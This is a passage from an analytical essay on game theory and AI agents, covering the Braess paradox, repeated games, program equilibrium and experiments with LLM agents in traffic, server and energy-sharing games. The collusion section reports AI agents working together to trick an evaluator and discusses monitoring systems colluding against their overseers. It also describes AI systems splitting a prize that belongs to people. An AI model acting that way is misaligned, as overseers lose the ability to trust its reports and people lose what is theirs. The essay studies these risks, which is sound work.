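Both contracts need an enforcer. Agents competing for power may not have one, and trusting each other without it can be much riskier for them than for drivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes Philip Pettit's idea of a "foul-dealer", whose defection leaves those who cooperated worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Pettit's example is disarmament, where a lone holdout can subjugate everyone who disarmed. One driver who breaks a pact of 18 only raises nine others' totals from 300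 to 310, still far below 360. In the contest for a prize of 100, however, two agents that fight keep 25 each, and an agent that disarms while its rival spends a single unit gets nothing.

### When the same agents meet again

If the drivers make the same trip every day, they can punish one another without a court. Suppose all 18 keep to the old routes, and each intends to cross the bridge on every later trip if anyone ever crosses it. A driver who breaks the arrangement pays 190 instead of 300 that day, a gain of 110, and then 360 instead of 300 on every later trip.

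Let δ be the weight a driver gives to the next trip compared with today's. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next trip. The future losses add up to 60δ + 60δ² + 60δ³ and so on, which equals 60δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is worthwhile if:

60δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 110, which means δ ≥ 110/170, or about 0.65

The threat is credible because everyone crossing is a Nash equilibrium, so nobody has to act against their own interest to carry it out.

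Holding back takes more patience when conditions are less favorable. In a pact of eight, cheating saves 60 and the pact is worth only 10 a day to each member, so δ must be at least 0.86. If the full group of 18 takes an extra day to notice a cheat, the threshold rises from 0.65 to 0.80. Even if each driver takes the bridge by accident on only one trip in a hundred, somebody will do so about one day in six, and the restraint will end for good. The drivers could instead go back to the old routes after two days of punishment, but that works only if δ is at least 0.94.

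Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't make it likely, because crossing every day remains an equilibrium however patient the drivers are. In the experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, volunteers played 40 rounds with the bridge open and mostly crossed it. Some other equilibria are lopsided. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) mention one for the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 70% of the time.

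The threat fails if everyone knows which trip is the last. Suppose it is the tenth. On that trip the drivers have no later trips to protect, so each of them crosses. On the ninth, they know that all of them will cross on the tenth whatever happens now, so they have nothing to lose by crossing then either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth trip, and so on back to the first.

Critics of this argument question whether players who had been cooperating would keep expecting one another to defect. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends a version of the argument for ideally rational and well-informed players, but stresses that it implies little about ordinary, imperfect ones. This is a problem for the view that capability brings restraint, because the argument applies more to agents the closer they come to this ideal.

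The argument from repetition also assumes that a cheat remains vulnerable in later rounds. A driver who crosses the bridge gains no protection from later traffic, but an AI system that used one betrayal to put itself beyond its rivals' reach would no longer face retaliation.

### Copies that choose alike

A developer can run many copies of the same AI system, and copies that face the same decision may well make the same choice. If all 18 drivers are exact copies, none can realistically expect to cross while the rest hold back, and each might reason as though it were choosing for all of them.

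Even so, the copies have to split up. If all 18 take the upper route, each has a cost of 390, which is worse than using the bridge. If each tosses a coin to choose between the old routes, the average cost is 305. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, prove that exact copies reasoning in this way must adopt the best strategy that all of them could share. Here, each copy crosses the bridge with probability 3/17 and otherwise tosses the coin, which lowers the average cost to about 302. If the copies had numbered license plates, odd numbers could take one old route and even numbers the other, at a cost of 300 each.

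Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each action by what it could expect to happen, given that it took that action. A copy that stays off the bridge has strong evidence that the others are staying off too, so it should stay off. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action causes. This copy's choice doesn't cause the other 17 copies' choices, so crossing is still the dominant option and this copy should cross.

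The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more, whatever is in the closed one, but people who take only the closed box usually find the million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both choices still have committed supporters.

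More capable agents might therefore hold back or cross, depending on which theory they follow. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable language models had attitudes more favorable to the evidential theory. If that trend continued, linked choices would matter more as models improved.

Most agents that meet won't be exact copies of each other. Because two agents built on the same language model can still differ in their instructions or surrounding software, Kundu and colleagues use a similarity score, b, which is the chance that another agent will change its strategy in the same way if this one does. An agent that gives b any weight is already using roughly evidential reasoning.

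Suppose all 18 drivers are on the bridge, and one of them considers staying off occasionally. That driver would pay 30 more on those trips. But at a similarity of b, it also expects 17b of the other drivers to stay off as often as it does, and each of them saves it 10. The change is worthwhile if 170b is more than 30, so b must exceed about 18%. At a similarity of 50%, drivers in equilibrium stay off the bridge about 43% of the time and pay about 315 on average.

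This is a low threshold, because the bridge saves each driver only 30 when everyone uses it, while a general change of habit would save much more. But b is hard to know. Some of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated because of scores based on random noise. A driver who trusted such a score could end up alone on an old route, paying 390.

### Programs that can read one another

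Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute over decision theories by considering the agents' designers instead of the agents. A designer who chooses how an agent will respond to others can cause those others to act differently if they can see the choice.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) covers the case in which agents can fully inspect each other's decision procedures. Each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the others before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, both cooperate. A player who submitted a different program would face a defector and could do no better than under mutual defection. The pair of programs is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, known as a program equilibrium.

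The drivers could use a similar program that chooses the route assigned to the driver's number if all 18 programs are identical, and the bridge otherwise. In Tennenholtz's general version, each program receives its player's number as input, so identical programs can send nine cars along each route, and everyone pays 300. If one driver submits a different program, the other 17 cross the bridge and that driver pays at least 360.

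Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others combined against it. For each driver, that means a cost of at most 360. This allows everyone to keep crossing the bridge, and it also allows some unfair arrangements, such as ten drivers crossing at a cost of 280 each while eight stay off the bridge at a cost of 350 each. Being able to make binding promises therefore doesn't determine which promises agents will make, and Hammond and colleagues list threats and extortion among its risks.

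#### Verification and newcomers

Tennenholtz's result assumes that each player runs the program it shows and that every program finishes running. With large AI models, even reading the other program is hard. Oesterheld and colleagues note that at least one model would have to take as input another model with as many parameters as itself, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs.

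Requiring identical text also makes the arrangement fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different version of the same program. The two versions defect against each other, although both programmers wanted the same thing.

Suppose a 19th driver arrives with an unfamiliar program. If the original 18 insist on identical programs, all 19 cross and pay 380 each. If the original drivers tolerate the newcomer and keep to their old routes, the newcomer crosses for 200 while each of them pays 310. Tolerance saves each original driver 70, but it gives the newcomer no reason to join and encourages others to stay outside too. Since people can copy AI systems cheaply, an agreement among them could face a steady supply of newcomers.

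Researchers have proposed programs that respond to what another program does rather than to how its author wrote it. One type cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs will cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. But it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network, so Cooper and colleagues prefer programs that simulate the other program and respond to what it does. In the simplest version, a program cooperates without running the simulation with a small probability, ε, and otherwise copies what the other does in the simulation. The random element stops the two from simulating each other forever.

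This version doesn't extend easily to larger groups. Each of the 18 drivers' programs would simulate 17 others, each of which would simulate 17 more. The simulations would multiply without end unless ε were at least 16/17, and a program that holds back 94% of the time without simulating the others is easy to exploit. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, so that the simulations all stop at the same depth. This requires a source of randomness that all the agents trust.

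#### Cooperation from a single number

Oesterheld and colleagues require much less transparency. Their agents see only a number that measures how differently the two make the decision at hand. In one example, a player who cooperates gives the other 3, and a player who defects gets 1. Each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number is at or below it. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

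If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, which raises its average payoff by 0.2. But the 0.1 gap between their thresholds makes the other player defect 10% of the time, which lowers the first player's average payoff by 0.3. Lowering the threshold therefore leaves the first player worse off.

This kind of cooperation depends on the number being accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator might supply it, or that agents might be able to see that they came from the same code. Agents may also fail to learn to cooperate this way even when they could. In a more complex version of the game, neural networks trained only against each other ended up defecting in all 26 runs. When they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves, they reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs.

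### Agreement at other people's expense

A pact to stay off the bridge also helps drivers who haven't joined it, but many agreements harm outsiders. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* compares the Braess paradox with price competition between two sellers, who could escape their dilemma at their customers' expense. Conditional commitments can help sellers do this. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that if all the sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for each.

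Cars can also form agreements that make traffic worse. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated 15 vehicles choosing between two routes, ten of them autonomous and able to coordinate. At first all 15 took the shorter route, which was a Nash equilibrium and minimized total travel time. But an adaptive traffic light gave the longer route more green time if at least two vehicles used it.

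None of the cars could gain by switching alone. Three autonomous cars that switched together cut their trips from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57. Another autonomous car, which they had left out, took 77 seconds instead of 27, and the average for the ten autonomous cars rose from about 48 to 57. The average also rose for the human drivers, who couldn't join the planning. Psarou and colleagues found that such clubs could form under 244 combinations of settings, but also proved that none could form in this network if the traffic light didn't adapt. Their study shows that harmful clubs are possible but doesn't establish that they are common.

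For AI safety, the most worrying agreements are those between systems that are supposed to check each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if each system is tempted to report the other's misbehavior, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the people in charge want them to defect. They also point to reports of AI agents working together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others.

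In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about the other. More transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. They conclude that controlling what AI agents can know about one another matters for safety. But the transparency that would help two systems collude against their overseers would also let them end a wasteful arms race.

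People might be able to detect some agreements from agents' choices. *Deviate or Not* (2024) uses specially designed games, including one based on the Braess paradox, to identify which agents belong to the same coalition. In the 18-driver network, when everyone is on the bridge, a driver who cares only about their own trip never leaves it. In a group of five that pools its costs, one member could leave, pay 30 more and save the other four 40 between them. An observer who saw a driver do this would have some reason to suspect an agreement, although the driver might just be generous.

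Even a perfect agreement among AI systems could leave people no safer, because it could remove the systems' reason to fight each other without removing their reason to take what belongs to people. Suppose the prize of 100 belongs to people, and two systems would each keep 25 after fighting over it. If the systems can read and trust each other's programs, they can agree to split the prize without fighting, and each keeps 50. People still lose the whole prize, and each system they face has twice as much as it would have had after a fight.

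A better agreement would include people. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs in the relevant sense, so human institutions could in principle take part, but people would need something to offer. If the two systems expect to fight over the prize, a binding deal that gives each a little more than 25 would be enough to make both leave it alone. If they expect to split it peacefully, each would want more than 50, so people would have to offer more than the prize is worth.

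## Do AI agents take an option that pays each and costs all?

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that agents can work out which choice serves them best. Researchers have begun to test this with LLM agents, which are large language models that make decisions on their own. When a group of these agents does badly, its members may all be following their own incentives, as the drivers on the bridge do, or they may be failing to follow them. To tell which, one can check whether any single agent could have gained by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. If none could, as at the equilibrium in a Braess paradox, the agents were all following their incentives.

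### GPT-4o on the bridge

Goodyear and colleagues put 18 agents, all running on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the 18-driver network for 40 rounds. In each round, an agent received 400 points and kept what was left after its travel cost. The experimenters instructed each agent to maximize its own payoff, adapting the instructions that Rapoport and colleagues gave their human volunteers.

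A language model can use information about earlier rounds only if its prompt includes it. Goodyear and colleagues varied this information in three ways. They gave agents either the full transcript of their game, including their own earlier answers, or a short summary. They reported either the points an agent had earned or its regret, which is the number of extra points its best route would have earned. They also showed either how many drivers had taken each route or only the agent's own route. The table shows how many of the 18 agents used the bridge on average.

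| What the agent saw of past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Points, and everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Points, and its own routes only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, and everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, and its own routes only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The human volunteers' average of 14.8 is within the agents' range. Summarizing the past, reporting regret and leaving out other drivers' routes each raised bridge use in every comparison that can be made from the table. With all three changes, agents crossed the bridge on 98% of their trips. The paradox then appeared almost in full, and an agent already crossing would not have gained if it alone had changed route.

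Seeing their regret probably had such a strong effect on the agents because it left them less to work out. On this network, only an agent that crosses the bridge has zero regret, so an agent that repeats whatever brought no regret will end up crossing without understanding the network. An agent that sees only its points has to compare the routes itself, and the points can mislead it because crossing a crowded bridge earns fewer points than an old route did when traffic was light.

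The low figure of 4.7 seems to reflect confusion rather than restraint. In an average round of that condition, a driver on an old route would have saved about 85 by crossing the bridge instead (a new calculation from the average number of drivers on each route). One agent avoided the bridge because its first link had been busy, and chose a route that nobody had taken the round before. Agents with full transcripts also did badly on the network without a bridge, where the emptier of the two routes carried only about 15% of the drivers on average, instead of half.

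Another agent, which was given a summary of points and everyone's routes, considered the risk that all the others would reason as it did and crowd the bridge. That is a fair description of the paradox, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to stay off the bridge. These stated reasons are weak evidence, because Goodyear and colleagues took them from one agent in the last round of one run per condition, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose.

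Unlike GPT-4o, people moved toward the equilibrium when they had information about others. In the larger Braess network that Gisches and Rapoport studied, students who saw everyone's routes approached equilibrium faster than those who saw only the traffic on their own. Because equilibrium was the worse outcome, the students with the more limited view earned 11% more while the extra links were open.

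The bridge is an easy test in one respect, because the same route is best for every driver. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that LLM agents have more trouble reaching a stable outcome when that outcome requires them to randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, they tend to favor some moves instead of playing each a third of the time. Identical agents have a similar problem when the best result requires them to do different things.

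### A warning that kept drivers on the slow road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, a choice between two identical roads. A nearly empty road takes about 20 minutes and a road carrying everyone takes 100, so an even split gives each agent a 60-minute trip. The even split is a Nash equilibrium and the best result for the group, so individual and collective interests don't conflict here, unlike on the bridge.

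Each agent saw its own last five trips and a daily traffic broadcast. Ezaki and colleagues tried four versions of the broadcast, running each version ten times for 60 rounds.

| Daily broadcast | Average travel time in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 |

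Without a broadcast, almost every agent switched roads each day. An agent that had a slow trip moved to the other road and found nearly everyone else there. Switching would have been the right choice if the others had kept to their routes from the day before, but they switched for the same reason.

The warning produced a different failure, in which about 96% of the agents used the same road and most stayed on it day after day. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95 minutes, and a driver who switched alone would need 26, a saving of 69. Agents rarely switched, and those that reached the emptier road typically went back the next day, even though the trip had been fast. In the run where Ezaki and colleagues classified the agents' stated reasons, 89% mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding one. Each agent apparently ignored the tip because it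 expected the rest to follow it, and because they all reasoned alike, hardly any did. None of the ten runs escaped this pattern when they were continued to round 100.

Ezaki and colleagues point out that this outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, so the loss is not an example of Braess's paradox. Drivers on these two roads lose because they don't follow their individual incentives, whereas drivers on the bridge lose because each correctly does.

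Broadcasting the previous day's travel times along with the warning helped only partly, cutting the average travel time from 95 minutes to 86. In other runs, the experimenters replaced the warning with travel times halfway through. Nearly all the agents rushed to the empty road the next day, so the jam moved there and took several more days to ease. Warning only some of the agents worked better. In groups of 20 where unwarned agents saw travel times instead, the average was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned.

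The result also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash became more reluctant to take the emptier road after the warning, but their travel times rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes, and neither locked onto one road. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering cut its average travel time under the warning from 92 minutes to 70 or 75, depending on how much it reasoned. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default amount of reasoning, locked onto one road even when it received the tip without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes. It didn't lock with reasoning turned off. Thinking about what others will do can evidently make an agent worse at finding its best response, at least when the others are copies thinking the same thing. The instructions may have encouraged this, since every version asked agents to consider how other drivers might react.

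### People who took the road the agents avoided

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20 and paid each a bonus that grew as their own travel times fell. The groups averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw yesterday's travel times or the tip with its warning. Of 119 people who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning, 38 said they usually took the faster-looking road and 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch. These opposing habits probably balanced out, which could not happen among agents that nearly all had the same habit.

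Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4-mini agents, and all received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's average time | Agents' average time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 |

People took the tipped road 65% of the time when the group had five agents and 91% of the time when it had 15. If all 15 agents are on one road and the five people are on the other, the agents' trips take 80 minutes and the people's take 40. An agent that switched alone would cut its trip to 44 minutes, while a person who switched alone would need 84. (These last two figures are new calculations.) So the people had found their best responses and the agents had not. The people apparently learned this from experience, without knowing much about their opponents. When agents made up a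 quarter of the group, people guessed on average that agents made up 63% of it.

An agent that misses its own incentive in this way leaves other drivers better off at its user's expense. A driver might also give up the bridge out of concern for others, but nothing suggests that the agents meant to be generous.

### New capacity that agents crowd into

A later experiment by the same researchers more closely resembles opening a road, because new capacity appears and agents must decide whether to use it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents submitted jobs to two simulated servers before a deadline. One server had failed and then recovered, but the agents' status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. Each agent's goal was to complete its own job.

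The agents first had to discover that the failed server had recovered. In one test, Ezaki and colleagues fixed the earlier rounds so that every agent had used only the working server. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 then never tried the recovered server in 1,152 decisions, until the researchers added 69 words explaining that a failed server could come back. Even then, the result depended on the layout of the status report. About 1% of agents tried the server when the report was compact, but 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents did when a more detailed report gave the same capacities. Bostrom's inference requires agents to notice which means are useful, and here that depended on a few lines of text.

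In a second test, nine agents with unfinished jobs had one decision left. The recovered server could process six jobs and the other server two, so the group could complete eight. The agents also saw a record showing that the recovered server had just completed a job. Four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, sent nearly every request to the recovered server. They completed about six jobs and left the other server idle. An agent in that crowd had a six-in-nine chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed if it alone had moved to the idle server. A fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most of its requests to the smaller server and completed fewer than five jobs on average.

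So this outcome wasn't an equilibrium either, and neither greater capability nor more information reliably prevented it. Sol and Opus reasoned before answering but still crowded together. The agents did not at first know how many competitors remained, but even when Ezaki and colleagues told them, Haiku agents kept choosing the recovered server every time.

Two of the models did better when the agents differed from one another. Giving each agent its own random number, with no instruction about how to use it, raised Sol's average from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25 and Gemini's from about 5.0 to 7.25. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol averaged only 5.1 and Gemini 5.5. Separate numbers gave otherwise identical agents a way to choose differently, much as license plates could help identical drivers split between two roads. But Haiku still sent every request to the recovered server, and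 Luna barely changed.

### Slow learners on a Braess network

*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) returns to a true Braess network, with a much simpler kind of AI. Its 200 simulated commuters use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each commuter keeps a running estimate of every route's travel time, usually takes the route with the lowest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the estimate after each trip. The learning rate determines how much one trip changes the estimate. Half the commuters start from one place and half from another, and all go to the same destination.

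Adding a free link raises the commuters' total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the lowest total they could achieve stays at 300. When all the commuters learned at the same rate, their total settled between the two. They did worse than they could have, even though they had no verbal instructions and did not model one another. They also stopped short of equilibrium, which suggests that some of them could still have gained by switching.

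Michailidis and colleagues then gave commuters from one starting point a higher learning rate than those from the other. Once the link opened, the slower learners had longer trips, and the gap was widest when one group learned five times as fast as the other. The gap lasted until the end of the simulation, although total travel time was about the same as when everyone learned equally fast. The slower learners therefore bore more of the loss, unlike in the 18-driver equilibrium, where every driver loses the same 60.

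In the same researchers' model of the Amsterdam metro, by contrast, new lines reduced total travel cost at equilibrium, though faster learners still often gained more from them than slower ones.

### Incentives and instructions

Of the experiments with language models, only those by Goodyear and colleagues gave agents an option that benefits each agent who takes it but leaves the group worse off. The share of trips on which agents took it ranged from 26% to 98%, although the payoffs stayed the same. That range is too wide to support a general claim that AI agents follow individual incentives, but the results do support the narrower claim that GPT-4o followed the incentive when its prompt made the incentive easy to see. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and Goodyear and colleagues proposed repeating the work with models that reason before answering.

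Better models are likely to affect the two kinds of loss differently. Staying on a road that takes 95 minutes when another takes 26 is a mistake that a more capable agent might avoid, though GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 show that progress is uneven. On the Braess network, better play leads to worse results. The summaries that brought GPT-4o's choices closer to equilibrium also generally lowered its earnings once the bridge was open.

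These experiments provide less evidence about AI agents' own preferences, because the researchers assigned each language model a self-interested goal and measured how well it pursued that goal. With different instructions, the models might have chosen differently for the same payoffs. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents consistently tended to cooperate when their goals spanned several rounds and the game was presented as non-zero-sum, and that much of their written reasoning was about fairness.

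## Do AI agents hold back when holding back would pay them all?

A driver who leaves the crowded bridge shows restraint, giving up 30 so that the others can save more than that in total. Many experiments on cooperation among LLM agents seem to be about this kind of choice but don't contain a social dilemma, where each agent gains by taking an action that leaves everyone worse off if they all take it. If an agent loses nothing by helping, or if taking too much also hurts the taker, a failure to cooperate is a mistake or a quirk rather than the result of a dilemma like the drivers'. As in the road experiments, it also matters whether the instructions gave the agents a selfish goal.

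### Five agents and one server

The closest match to the bridge is a test involving computing power, a resource that nearly any AI system could use. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up five agents that produced images, text, video, code and speech on one server with 20 units of computing power. In each round, an agent could ask for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests came to 20 or less, every agent got what it asked for. Otherwise, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)². Because of the square, an overloaded server delivers less than 20 units in total. If all five agents ask for 8, the total is 40, so the server cuts each request to a quarter and every agent gets 2.

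| What the other four ask for | Agent gets by asking for 4 | Agent gets by asking for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each | 4 | 5.6 |
| 8 each | 1.2 | 2 |

Asking for 8 is better in both rows, and the formula implies that it is better whatever the others request. It is therefore a dominant option, yet when all five agents take it, each gets half of what it would have had if they had all asked for 4. (Apart from the case where all five ask for 8, these figures are new calculations.)

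Huang and colleagues told every agent to produce high-quality output, which takes computing power, and to stay within the server's limit. One version of the instructions ranked the agent's own output first, another ranked the limit first, and a third didn't rank them. In five rounds, repeated three times, no version eliminated the overload, which was worst when the agents' own output came first. Some agents kept their requests high even though a report after each round showed how much the server had cut.

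These agents took an option that benefited each of them individually but hurt them as a group, and the incentive explains only part of their behavior. An agent whose first goal is to stay within the limit has no obvious reason to ask for a lot. It may have expected the others to overload the server anyway, in which case holding back would have achieved little, or it may have followed its instructions badly.

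In another of their experiments, two agents cooperated at a third agent's expense. Three agents, each seeking its own profit, needed ten hours apiece on a single processor, and only 20 of the available hours were cheap. An agent that had just finished part of its job could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, the first agent did this, and it never chose the agent already next in line. Sometimes it explained that it wanted an ally, and sometimes that it could unsettle its rivals at no cost to itself. When the move was free, the two allies tended to use up the cheap hours, and the third agent couldn't afford to finish. An $80 fee ended the alliance early. Although the queue isn't a social dilemma, it shows that agents can cooperate to monopolize a resource as well as to share it.

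### A reserve that runs dry

Survival is the first item on Bostrom's list of useful means. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose assigned goal was close to survival. Four copies of one language model each ran a household, and the households shared an energy reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied "for as long as the run lasts". They didn't ask it to protect the reserve, but they did warn it that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including that agent.

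After using the surplus it generated by day, each household still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, or 11 kWh for all four. The reserve could hold 60 kWh when in perfect condition, and it refilled each day in much the way that a fish population recovers:

refill = r × S × (1 − S/60)

Here S is the amount in the reserve and r sets how fast it refills. The refill is greatest, at 15r, when the reserve is half full, and falls to zero when the reserve is empty. The experimenters varied r so that the greatest refill was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh.

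GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 were each tested in ten runs of 24 rounds at every refill speed. All three maintained the reserve when the refill could cover the 11 kWh they needed, and took too much when it couldn't. At the slowest speed, they emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, with each model's average falling between rounds 14 and 20.

Restraint would have required only a small sacrifice. At the slowest speed, the four households had to do without about 1.8 kWh a night, less than half a kWh each, and each could switch off 3 kWh of flexible demand. Once the reserve was empty, it stopped refilling, so they lost the other 9.17 kWh as well. (These are new calculations that ignore some wear on the reserve.) But the damage within 24 rounds was modest. On average, the households bought between 17 and 40 kWh of expensive backup power, of the 960 kWh they needed. They bought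 nearly all of it in the second half, and the shortage would have continued.

On any single night the households face a social dilemma, because each agent gets all the benefit of the energy it draws and bears only part of the harm from depleting the reserve. This dilemma may disappear over a long run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely self-interested households would do if each chose one fixed policy for the whole run. These households preserved the reserve when each round counted for 95% as much as the one before, but at 90% they drained it about as badly as the worst of the real groups did. Selfish but patient agents would have kept their supply. The real agents had a long-term goal but acted as though they were impatient. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning or a poor understanding of how the reserve refills could have the same effect.

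Unlike the drivers on the bridge, these agents probably didn't get the best result available to them, given what the others did. This is uncertain because the calculation covered only fixed policies and found only an approximate equilibrium. An agent that could change its policy every night might gain by drawing heavily even if it were patient.

### Generosity on instruction

Changing the goal in agents' instructions can change how they treat one another. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) put five small language models in a simulated economy for 30 rounds. Each agent used energy to generate text, including its reasoning, and earned energy by answering exam questions correctly. If it ran out, it shut down until another agent donated some. The researchers told every agent to survive. They also told agents in some groups to maximize their own energy and agents in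 other groups to maximize the group's total.

In the basic version of the experiment, agents with the selfish goal never donated. With the shared goal, donations made up 29% of one agent's actions and between 3% and 13% of three others'. Almost all the donations went to the two largest models, which kept shutting down because they used energy faster than they earned it. Some of the donors then ran out of energy too. All five agents earned less energy than they spent under the shared goal, while the three smaller ones had a surplus under the selfish goal. The groups told to maximize their total energy therefore probably ended up with a smaller total.

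Since donations did the group so little good, the agents that refused to donate weren't sacrificing a common benefit for a private one. Their reluctance to sabotage one another is weak evidence of restraint. In one version, an agent could spend 10 energy to cancel the reward for a job. One agent did so four times across all the runs, and only under the selfish goal. But sabotage earned no energy, so an agent that cared only about its own total had little reason to use it.

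Communication prevented some clashes over jobs, but the agents did better overall without it. Before acting, they recommended jobs to one another, since agents that solved the same job had to split the reward. Without this discussion, the average number of clashes rose from about 13 to 21 per run under the selfish goal and from 9 to 21 under the shared one. But discussion used energy. Without it, agents shut down less often, which accounts for part of the rise in clashes, and nearly all of them earned more per unit of energy spent. Advice is often enough to prevent a clash because each agent gains by avoiding one, whereas in a social dilemma an agent can promise to hold back and still gain by breaking the promise.

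Huang and colleagues tested communication in a market where that temptation existed. Three sellers, told to maximize their own profit over ten rounds, could message one another, and the seller with the lowest price in each round won the whole market. In four of 15 runs, they kept prices high or pushed them up, a form of restraint that helps sellers at their customers' expense. Three of those four runs used instructions that gave the sellers a patient personality, but five runs per version of the instructions are too few to show that the personality made the difference.

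### Truces in repeated games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models on 38 games, including several versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The sample prompt gives the rules, the points for each outcome and the history of play, but doesn't tell the model what to aim for. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' own tendencies than results from experiments that assign a selfish goal.

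The models played similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to an analysis that Affonso cites.

The two extremes come from different tests. Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and they played each combination once. The other 16, mostly cheaper models that included GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. The difference in opponents could matter a good deal for a model like Opus 4.6, which cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection. It can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, because GPT-5 Nano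 almost never cooperated, even after its opponent had.

Affonso concludes that the best predictor of how much a model cooperates is its developer. Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated at rates within 2.5 percentage points of one another, but its two cheaper models cooperated only about 40% of the time. The other large developers' models varied even more, from 1.5% to 54% at OpenAI and from 8% to 57% at Google. Google's models became more cooperative over successive generations, while OpenAI's small models became less cooperative. Anyone who relied on one model's restraint would have to test it again after an upgrade.

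Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the players knew this. Backward induction implies that they should have defected throughout. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and about 57% of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. This comparison is fairer because all three models faced the same kind of fixed opponents. Gemini's pattern fits an agent that holds back only while others can punish it. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that they don't apply backward induction here.

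#### Longer memories

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that a longer memory often made restraint harder, even though agents can only reward or punish what they remember. They had copies of seven openly available models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They instructed the agents to aim for long-term rewards and told them that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. For the 18 drivers, a 65% chance of another trip would be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

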